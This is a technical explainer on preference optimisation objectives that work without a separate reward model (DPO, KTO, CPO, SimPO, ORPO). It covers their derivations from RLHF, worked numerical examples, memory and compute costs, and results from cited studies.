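# Preference Optimisation Without a Separate Reward Model: DPO, ORPO, KTO and Related Objectives

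## Preference pairs and the two-stage method that direct objectives replace

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which is better. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. A loss that does this is called a direct preference objective. The paper's objective is known as DPO, and KTO, CPO, SimPO and ORPO followed in 2024, each with experiments in its favour. It is hard to tell whether the newer objectives are better or were only better tuned in those experiments.

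### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

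$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $T$ the number of tokens. The language model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is usually called the policy and is written $\pi$. Logarithms are natural. No term in the sum can be above zero, so nearly every added token lowers the response's log-probability. For example, a response of twenty tokens, each with a probability of about one in eight, has a log-probability of roughly −42.

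Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) point out in *SimPO* that longer responses tend to have lower summed log-probabilities, so they divide the sum by the number of tokens to get an average. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) also use the average in *ORPO*, but they write it as log P, which other papers use for the sum. Anyone comparing formulas across papers has to check which one log P means.

Each response in a preference pair has one log-probability under the policy and another under the reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model, which developers usually make just before preference training begins.

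| | Tokens | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference model | Average per token, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 20 | −42 | −45 | −2.10 |
| Rejected response | 40 | −50 | −46 | −1.25 |

The chosen response has the higher total log-probability, −42 against −50, which makes it about 3,000 times as probable under the policy. The rejected response has the higher average log-probability per token, with a typical token probability of about 0.29 against 0.12. Relative to the reference model, the chosen response has gained 3 units of log-probability and the rejected one has lost 4. All three comparisons are correct, and the direct objectives differ partly in which of them they use.

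### Supervised fine-tuning and its limits

Before any preference training, most developers run supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example responses and adjust the model to raise the probability of those responses, token by token, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

often averaged over tokens. The subscript $\theta$ marks the parameters that training changes. This is how a raw model, which merely continues text, learns to answer questions in the expected format.

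The SFT loss contains examples to copy but none to avoid. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose alongside that of the chosen ones, because both are dialogue on the same subject and SFT had made the model better at dialogue in general.

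SFT also ties the model to the quality of its examples. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, checked this in machine translation, where the examples are human translations that people tend to treat as the gold standard. For translation into English, two automatic scorers rated a 13-billion-parameter model's output above the human version in 73% and 60% of cases, though the human versions mostly scored higher for translation out of English. Judged by these scores, training such a model to imitate the human text more closely would often make its translations into English worse.

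### What a preference pair records

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. It is usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for winning and $l$ for losing. In the standard procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes both responses and a human labeller picks one. Preference pairs are appealing partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves.

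Many pairs involve no human judge. For some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues had the model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with PairRM, an existing model for ranking responses, and kept the best and the worst as the pair. So a method that uses no reward model during training may still depend on one for its labels.

The label also records only which response was preferred, not by how much, and a rejected response is not necessarily bad. Xu and colleagues used good but imperfect translations as their rejected examples so that the model would learn to get the details right.

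### Stage one: from comparisons to a reward model

To turn an order into a score, RLHF needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has some underlying reward $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

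where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the rewards counts. Equal rewards give a coin toss, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, so the comparisons can never fix an absolute level of quality.

The model is convenient but not especially realistic. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists ways in which it fails. People's preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different attribute decides each comparison. Annotators also disagree, and a single reward function cannot represent two groups who want different things. Labels that are simply wrong are a further problem.

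Given the assumption, fitting the reward model is ordinary classification. Developers typically take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the pairs in the dataset, and $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters. The loss is small when the chosen response outscores the rejected one by a wide margin, and large when the order is reversed. For a single pair, the loss is 0.69 if the scores are tied, 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 if the rejected one leads by 2. Nearly all the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

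### Stage two: reward maximisation with a KL penalty

The second stage trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ against the finished reward model. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy itself writes. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which here is the SFT model. KL divergence measures that movement: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. (The same $\beta$ turns up again in DPO, where it multiplies the preference margin inside the loss.)

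Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy writes the chosen response from the example pair. That response's log-probability has risen from −45 to −42, so the penalty subtracts 0.3 from its reward. If the policy wrote the rejected response instead, the penalty would add 0.4, because that response's log-probability has fallen from −46 to −50. The penalty can raise the reward for individual responses, but it can't raise the average reward over everything the policy writes, because KL divergence is never negative.

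Without the penalty, the policy would learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including text it scores highly by mistake. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the policy close to the reference model. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, and an unconstrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty does not always prevent such failures. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained models on questions and answers from the StackExchange websites and found that reward optimisation made the text worse, as the models often learned to repeat their answers.

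Ordinary gradient descent can't optimise this objective directly, because generating a response involves sampling discrete tokens and gradients can't pass through that step. Developers use reinforcement learning instead, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses.

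### What the two stages cost

Standard PPO uses four models at once, which Santacroce and colleagues list as the policy, the reward model, the reference model, and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can distinguish a good result from an average one. Training updates the policy and the critic, while the reward and reference models stay frozen.

A model needs far more memory during training than when it is frozen. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, estimate about 18 bytes per parameter for a model in training, which covers its weights, gradients and optimiser state, and 2 bytes for a frozen one. For models of 7 billion parameters, that comes to 126 GB for SFT, 140 GB for DPO and 280 GB for PPO, excluding the intermediate values that a network stores while computing.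 Santacroce and colleagues put PPO at more than three times the memory of SFT. The PPO figures assume four models of equal size, but reward models can be smaller. OpenAI's InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

On this accounting, the big saving comes from dropping the critic and the reward model, and dropping the reference model as well saves only another 14 GB. Xu and colleagues, however, describe DPO as needing twice the memory of SFT. They trained just 0.1% of their model's parameters, which helps explain the difference. With so few trained parameters, the gradients and optimiser state take up almost no memory, so a second copy of the weights roughly doubles the total. If the dataset is fixed, developers can avoid keeping that second copy in memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, saving them and unloading the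 model.

Sampling also takes a lot of computing time. A model can process an existing response in a single pass but has to write a new one token by token. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts generation at more than 68% of RLHF's running time. Generation is slow partly because response lengths vary. In a million logged chatbot conversations, the median response had 378 tokens and the 95th percentile was 1,373, so many processors sit idle while a few long answers finish. Developers also cannot generate responses once and reuse them, because the policy changes with every update. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects estimates that generation takes from roughly 70% to over 90% of each training step, with the highest shares for long outputs. But in a PPO run that *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) timed, generation took 181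 of 582 seconds, and updates to the policy and the critic took most of the rest.

Training with a direct preference objective on a fixed set of pairs involves no sampling, so the policy gets feedback only on responses already in the dataset, not on those it currently writes. Direct objectives also have fewer settings to adjust. Srivastava and Aggarwal count five to seven main choices for SFT, two to four more for DPO, KTO or ORPO, and often a dozen or more interacting ones for PPO. Even with two to four extra settings, an experimenter can easily tune one method more carefully than another.

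### Two meanings of "reference-free"

People use "reference-free" to mean either that a method needs no reward model or that its training needs no reference model. All five direct objectives do without a reward model, but only some also do without a reference model. The second meaning is the useful one, and by it DPO and KTO are not reference-free, because both compare the policy with a frozen copy throughout training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* keeps the two meanings apart by calling DPO "reward-free", and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reserves "reference-free" for ORPO and SimPO. Even "reward-free" needs some care, since DPO still assigns each response an implicit reward, a score computed from the policy's own probabilities. In translation research, a "reference-free" metric grades a translation without comparing it with a human version.

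The five objectives also differ in the data and the starting point they need.

| Method | Reference model in training? | Pairs needed? | Separate SFT stage first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KTO | Yes | No, single responses marked desirable or undesirable | Usually |
| CPO | No | Yes | Yes, and the loss includes an SFT term |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Yes |
| ORPO | No | Yes | No, SFT happens within the same loss |

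Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *KTO* that a good enough pretrained model could skip SFT without losing quality when trained with KTO, while DPO always needed SFT for its best results. In DPO, the SFT model is both the starting point for training and the reference model. When a public dataset comes without the SFT model that wrote its responses, Rafailov and colleagues make a substitute by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. KTO can also use paired data by splitting each pair into two separate examples.

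## DPO: the language model as its own reward function

The second stage of RLHF takes a lot of compute, but there is an exact formula for the policy that best balances a given reward function against the KL penalty. The formula can be rearranged to give the reward function for which a given policy would be optimal. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the reward model's loss, so that fitting a reward function to the preference pairs and training the language model become one step. This is why their paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

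### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. Dividing the second-stage objective, reward minus KL penalty, by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

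The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$ when written in terms of $\pi^*$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. When $\beta$ is 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as probable relative to the others, while the same change requires an extra 1.0 of reward when $\beta$ is 1.

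This result predates DPO and is hard to use on its own, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ twenty-token responses.

### From the formula to a loss

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable constant is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both and cancels. What remains is a preference probability made entirely of quantities that a developer can compute. Rafailov and colleagues replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and take the negative log-probability of the recorded labels, exactly as for a reward model:

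$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The log-ratio $h_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response, and the difference between the two log-ratios is the preference margin. (Rafailov and colleagues count $\beta$ as part of the implicit reward. Keeping it outside, as here, makes comparison with other objectives easier.)

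Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to this form loses no generality if the policy can represent any distribution. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so they can be treated as equivalent. Each family of equivalent functions has exactly one member that equals $\beta$ times a log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every response some probability.

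### The example pair and the gradient

For the example pair, the implicit rewards are +3 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one, so the preference margin is 7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is 0.7 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.7)$, or about 0.403.

The implied preference probability, $\sigma(0.7)$, is only 67%, even though the policy is about 3,000 times as likely to write the chosen response as the rejected one. The reference model already favoured the chosen response by a factor of 2.7, so DPO subtracts the log of that factor from the policy's log-ratio, then multiplies the result by $\beta = 0.1$.

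The gradient of the loss shows what training does with such a pair. Writing $m$ for the preference margin,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right gives the direction of the update, raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ sets how strongly each pair counts. For the example pair it is 0.1 × 0.332, or about 0.033.

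| Preference margin | Scaled margin | Implied preference for the chosen response | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −0.7 | 33% | 1.103 | 0.067 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 67% | 0.403 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.005 |

Every pair starts with a margin of zero because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. During training, a pair gains weight if the policy comes to order it wrongly, and loses weight if its margin becomes large and positive. At this $\beta$ the weight falls slowly, and a pair with a margin of 7 still has two-thirds of its starting weight. $\beta$ also multiplies the whole gradient, so changing it changes the size of the updates too.

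Without the weight, training would push down the rejected response's log-probability at full strength indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried such an unweighted objective on summarisation, and the model produced text that kept repeating the word "when". DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so if a pair always carries the same label, no finite margin minimises its loss. This is the main criticism of DPO in the paper that introduced IPO, a later objective. The gradient in the main text of the DPO paper is correct, but the derivation in its appendix swaps the two responses inside the weight.

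### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding the same amount to both implicit rewards does not change the margin, and therefore does not change the loss. Suppose the policy's log-probabilities in the example each fell by 10, from −42 and −50 to −52 and −60. The implicit rewards would be −7 and −14, so the margin would still be 7 and the loss would still be 0.403. But the chosen response would be about 1,100 times less probable than under the reference model.

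This shift affects only the two responses in the pair, so the probability they lose has to go to other responses, possibly ones that no labeller ever compared. The shift in the derivation is harmless because it adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as having two probabilities to learn for each pair but only one constraint from the loss. In some solutions that satisfy this constraint, both probabilities collapse towards zero. Chosen responses do often become less likely during DPO training.

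Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the gap to a missing part of the loss. If people prefer the first response of a pair with probability $p$, and $z$ is its scaled margin over the second, the average loss on that pair splits into

$$-\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) z \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \,\big\|\, \sigma(z)\right) \;+\; \log 2$$

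where the KL term compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(z)$. The first term rewards agreement with the labels. The KL term ignores the labels and penalises any movement away from the reference model's odds. In the example, with $p = 1$, the three parts are −0.35, 0.06 and 0.69, which add up to 0.40.

If the KL term were computed over all possible pairs of responses, it would be zero only if the policy equalled the reference model, so it would determine every probability. Standard DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, so it constrains only the difference within each pair. Guo and colleagues prove that the full version removes the ambiguity whenever an optimum exists. Summing over all responses is infeasible, so they approximate the full version by treating all unlabelled responses as one artificial response, whose probability is one minus the total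 for the labelled ones.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled task, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the opening words of film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward and labelled six preference pairs for each of 25,000 openings. Across 22 training runs, including four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four KL targets for PPO, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly.

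GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. On news articles, which neither method had been trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. Human raters who compared the two methods' Reddit summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 made the same comparison, it preferred DPO's 54% of the time if the prompt asked for concision and 47% if it did not.

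The dialogue test used the HH-RLHF dataset and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO improved on the dataset's chosen responses and roughly matched a much more compute-intensive procedure that samples 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The test had no strong PPO baseline. The researchers tried a public PPO model but found no setting in which it beat the untuned base model.

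These results showed that DPO worked with almost no hyperparameter tuning. They were weaker evidence that DPO matched two-stage training in general, because the models were small and PPO's results depend heavily on how well it is run.

### When DPO and two-stage training agree

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. Their derivation supports this if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy can represent the optimal distribution, there is enough data covering the responses that matter, and the optimiser is perfect.

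Like DPO, two-stage training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so preferences that violate it tend to harm both methods. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the dataset has equally many pairs of each kind. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, and both methods would leave the reference model unchanged. Disagreement between annotators is just as hard to correct. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that one cannot infer the mix of preferences in a divided group from comparisons of two responses, and that rankings of three or more are necessary.

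*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the policy DPO converges to without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. DPO shifts probability towards responses that appear more often as chosen than as rejected, so the resulting policy depends heavily on the composition of the dataset, and the paper concludes that DPO and RLHF may converge to very different policies. A wrong preference model alone would not cause this difference. If the reward model and the policy could both represent any function, and the data covered every response, the two methods would fit the same wrong rewards and arrive at the same policy.

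**What the policy can represent.** A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't set each probability independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this alone can make DPO fail. In their example there are three responses and a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$, which gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising A therefore always lowers B. B is the best response, but nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C. DPO raises $\theta$ to fit the fact that A beats C. With $\beta$ at 2, it settles near 0.5:

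| Response | True reward | Probability before | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| B | 2 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The best response has become the least likely, and the average reward is lower than at the start. The labels are correct and unlimited, and the reference model covers all three responses equally. Two-stage training with the same one-parameter policy would learn the right rewards, lower $\theta$ and improve the average reward. DPO would also lower $\theta$ and improve the average if most comparisons were between A and B.

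A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and the example doesn't show how often large models fail this way. Gopalan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from real models. Their modified objective, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction for each response in the dataset to make up for what the policy cannot express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. These results fit their diagnosis but don't show that misspecification caused the gap.

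The reward model can be the weak link instead. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both reach the optimum | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage training at least as good | Either may win; equal if both can express the same rewards |

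In small experiments with GPT-2-large, Shi and colleagues weakened either the policy or the reward model by freezing some of its layers. Two-stage training did better than DPO when the policy was weakened, and worse when the reward model was. These runs used an online version of DPO that samples new pairs during training, so they are only indirect evidence about the fixed-data case.

Shi and colleagues also argue that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy's choice of each token depends on everything the reference model might write next. In a constructed task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, the reward model's error shrinks roughly as $k \log d / n$ with $n$ preference pairs, and DPO's only as $d/n$. When they cut the training data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000, ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit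 rewards by a growing margin.

DPO's early win over PPO on film reviews has been attributed to the weak reward model in that experiment. That can't fully explain the win, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. PPO probably fell short of its own optimum there, which a theory that assumes perfect optimisation can't account for.

DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss does not directly measure how far the policy has drifted on responses outside the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO therefore needs global coverage, meaning that no policy under consideration may make any response more than $C$ times as probable as the reference model does, for some fixed $C$. For two-stage training, it is enough that this bound holds for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. When coverage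 is only partial, DPO's policy can end up at an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalises this divergence.

A language model gives every response some probability, so a finite $C$ usually exists, but it can be very large. The chosen response in the example has a reference log-probability of −45, so a policy that always wrote it would need a $C$ of about $3 \times 10^{19}$, which is too large for the guarantee to mean much in practice. Global coverage also isn't sufficient by itself, since DPO fails in the three-response example even though $C$ is just 3.

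Song and colleagues suggest keeping the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adding a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples. On Reddit summaries, this gave a higher win rate and a smaller KL divergence than DPO. Another option is to collect new pairs from the current policy during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that DPO trained this way beat DPO on fixed data and improved steadily from round to round. Both remedies bring back some of the sampling that DPO eliminated.

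### Gains over the reference model

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a further condition, claiming that the two methods are equivalent if and only if the optimal RLHF policy makes every chosen response more probable than its rejected partner. This condition can easily fail. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 10 units of log-probability, the chosen response's true reward is higher by 0.7, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy shifts the gap by 0.7/0.1 = 7 units towards the chosen response, so the rejected response still leads by 3 units and is about 20 times as probable.

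But Yang and colleagues' equations show that this is also the optimum for RLHF, and DPO aims at the same policy when the preference probabilities are accurate. The Bradley–Terry model requires the chosen response to have the higher reward, not the higher probability. Their condition therefore isn't needed for the two methods to agree. It identifies cases where both may disappoint a user.

The underlying observation is still important. DPO's loss measures improvement over the reference model, so it can fall while the policy still prefers the wrong response. Yang and colleagues add that the gradient may become too weak to finish the correction, depending on the size of the initial gap. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the gradient weight drops from 0.050 to 0.027 as the policy closes a gap of 10 units, which still allows progress. For a gap of 50, it would drop below 0.001, and gaps that large are plausible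 when one response is much longer than the other. They subtract an extra amount from the scaled margin to keep the gradient larger for longer. They call this method Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), but it is unrelated to Contrastive Preference Optimization, which Xu and colleagues had introduced under the same initials two years earlier.

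## Scoring responses without a reference model: CPO and SimPO

DPO measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. This can mislead when the reference model heavily favours the wrong response, because the policy can improve on the reference model and still prefer that response. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO, Xu et al.) and SimPO leave the reference model out of the loss and score each response by the policy's log-probabilities.

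### What the reference model contributes

For each pair, the reference model supplies one number. Rearranging DPO's scaled margin shows where it enters:

$$\beta m = \beta\,\Delta_\theta - \beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. The second term never changes during training. Meng and colleagues interpret it as a target, different for each pair, that the policy's difference has to exceed. In the example pair, the policy favours the chosen response by 8 units and the reference model favours it by 1, so the preference margin is 7.

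Without a reference model, developers don't have to run a second, frozen model or keep its weights in memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saved at 70 to 140 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. But when Meng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 processors, SimPO took only about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation. Developers can also compute the reference log-probabilities in advance and store them, so saving time and memory is only a modest reason to remove the reference model.

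Removing the reference model also means that the loss can no longer be derived from the RLHF objective as DPO's is, because that derivation starts from a penalty for moving away from the reference model. At the start of training, DPO gives all pairs equal weight, but without a reference model, pairs that the SFT model already ranks correctly get less weight than pairs it ranks wrongly.

### Replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution

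Xu and colleagues derive CPO by making the reference distribution uniform, so that its two terms cancel. This works if every whole response has the same probability. It doesn't work if every token has the same probability, because a longer response then multiplies more factors together. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, such a model gives a response of $|y|$ tokens a log-probability of $-|y| \log V$, and the preference margin becomes

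$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + \big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big) \log V$$

For a vocabulary of 50,000, $\log V$ is about 10.8. The chosen response in the example is 20 tokens shorter than the rejected one, so the length term is −216 and the margin falls from 8 to −208. Almost every token in fluent text has a probability above 1 in 50,000, so the longer response gets far more reward simply because it has more tokens. CPO drops the length term, so the margin stays at 8.

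Averaging over tokens removes the problem. The uniform model's average log-probability is $-\log V$ for a response of any length, so the two reference terms cancel, leaving the difference between the policy's two averages, which is SimPO's preference margin. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also goes from CPO's uniform reference to per-token averages, but justifies the switch by the way models generate text.

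### CPO: summed log-probabilities and a supervised term

The CPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The second term is the SFT loss on the chosen response. Xu and colleagues derive it from a constraint that keeps the policy close to the distribution of preferred responses, so it partly replaces the reference model's stabilising effect.

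They support the first term with a theorem that it is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss that would result if the reference model were an ideal policy matching the preferred responses. The bound is too loose to give the term much support. The same inequality holds for any reference model if the constant is $\beta$ times that model's log-probability for the rejected response, since it requires only that no probability exceeds one. In the example, with $\beta$ at 0.1, CPO's first term is 0.37, and the bound guarantees only that the DPO loss is below 4.97. The actual DPO loss is 0.40.

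The SFT term can easily outweigh the preference term. In the example, the preference term pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of 0.031, and the SFT term with a weight of 1. Averaging the SFT term over the response's 20 tokens, as much training code does, reduces its weight to 0.05.

Xu and colleagues tested CPO on a 13-billion-parameter translation model, with about 22,000 pairs. For translation out of English, CPO raised one automatic scorer's average score from 82.7 to 85.7, while DPO lowered it to 82.1 and SFT on the chosen translations lowered it to 82.4. The team had also used that scorer to help choose the preferred translations, but human raters confirmed an improvement on 400 Chinese-to-English translations, scoring CPO's output 5.16 out of 6 and the original model's 4.86. The experiment doesn't show that removing the reference model helped, because adding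 the same SFT term to DPO also improved DPO's results significantly.

### SimPO: per-token averages and a target margin

SimPO has no SFT term. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right] - \gamma\right)$$

The implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, and $\gamma$ is a target margin that is the same for every pair. Meng and colleagues generally recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. Their $\beta$ is much larger than DPO's usual 0.1 because differences between average log-probabilities are much smaller than differences between summed log-probabilities.

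In the example pair the averages are −2.10 and −1.25, so the preference margin is −0.85. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the calculation is

$$2 \times (-0.85) - 1 = -2.70, \qquad -\log \sigma(-2.70) \approx 2.77$$

**Length normalisation.** SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length, which is meant to stop the loss from favouring long responses. When the chosen response is the longer one, a loss based on summed log-probabilities has to raise its token probabilities a lot before it overtakes the rejected response. Meng and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to assign inflated probabilities to long sequences in general. Normalisation also changes how much each token contributes to the gradient. DPO gives every token in a pair the same weight, so longer responses produce larger updates. In SimPO, if one response has 20 tokens and the other has 40, each token in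 the shorter one has twice the weight.

Their ablation supports this account. They measured length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they had fine-tuned from the base version scored 21.5% with SimPO and 11.9% when length normalisation was removed. The unnormalised version wrote long, repetitive text. Across held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

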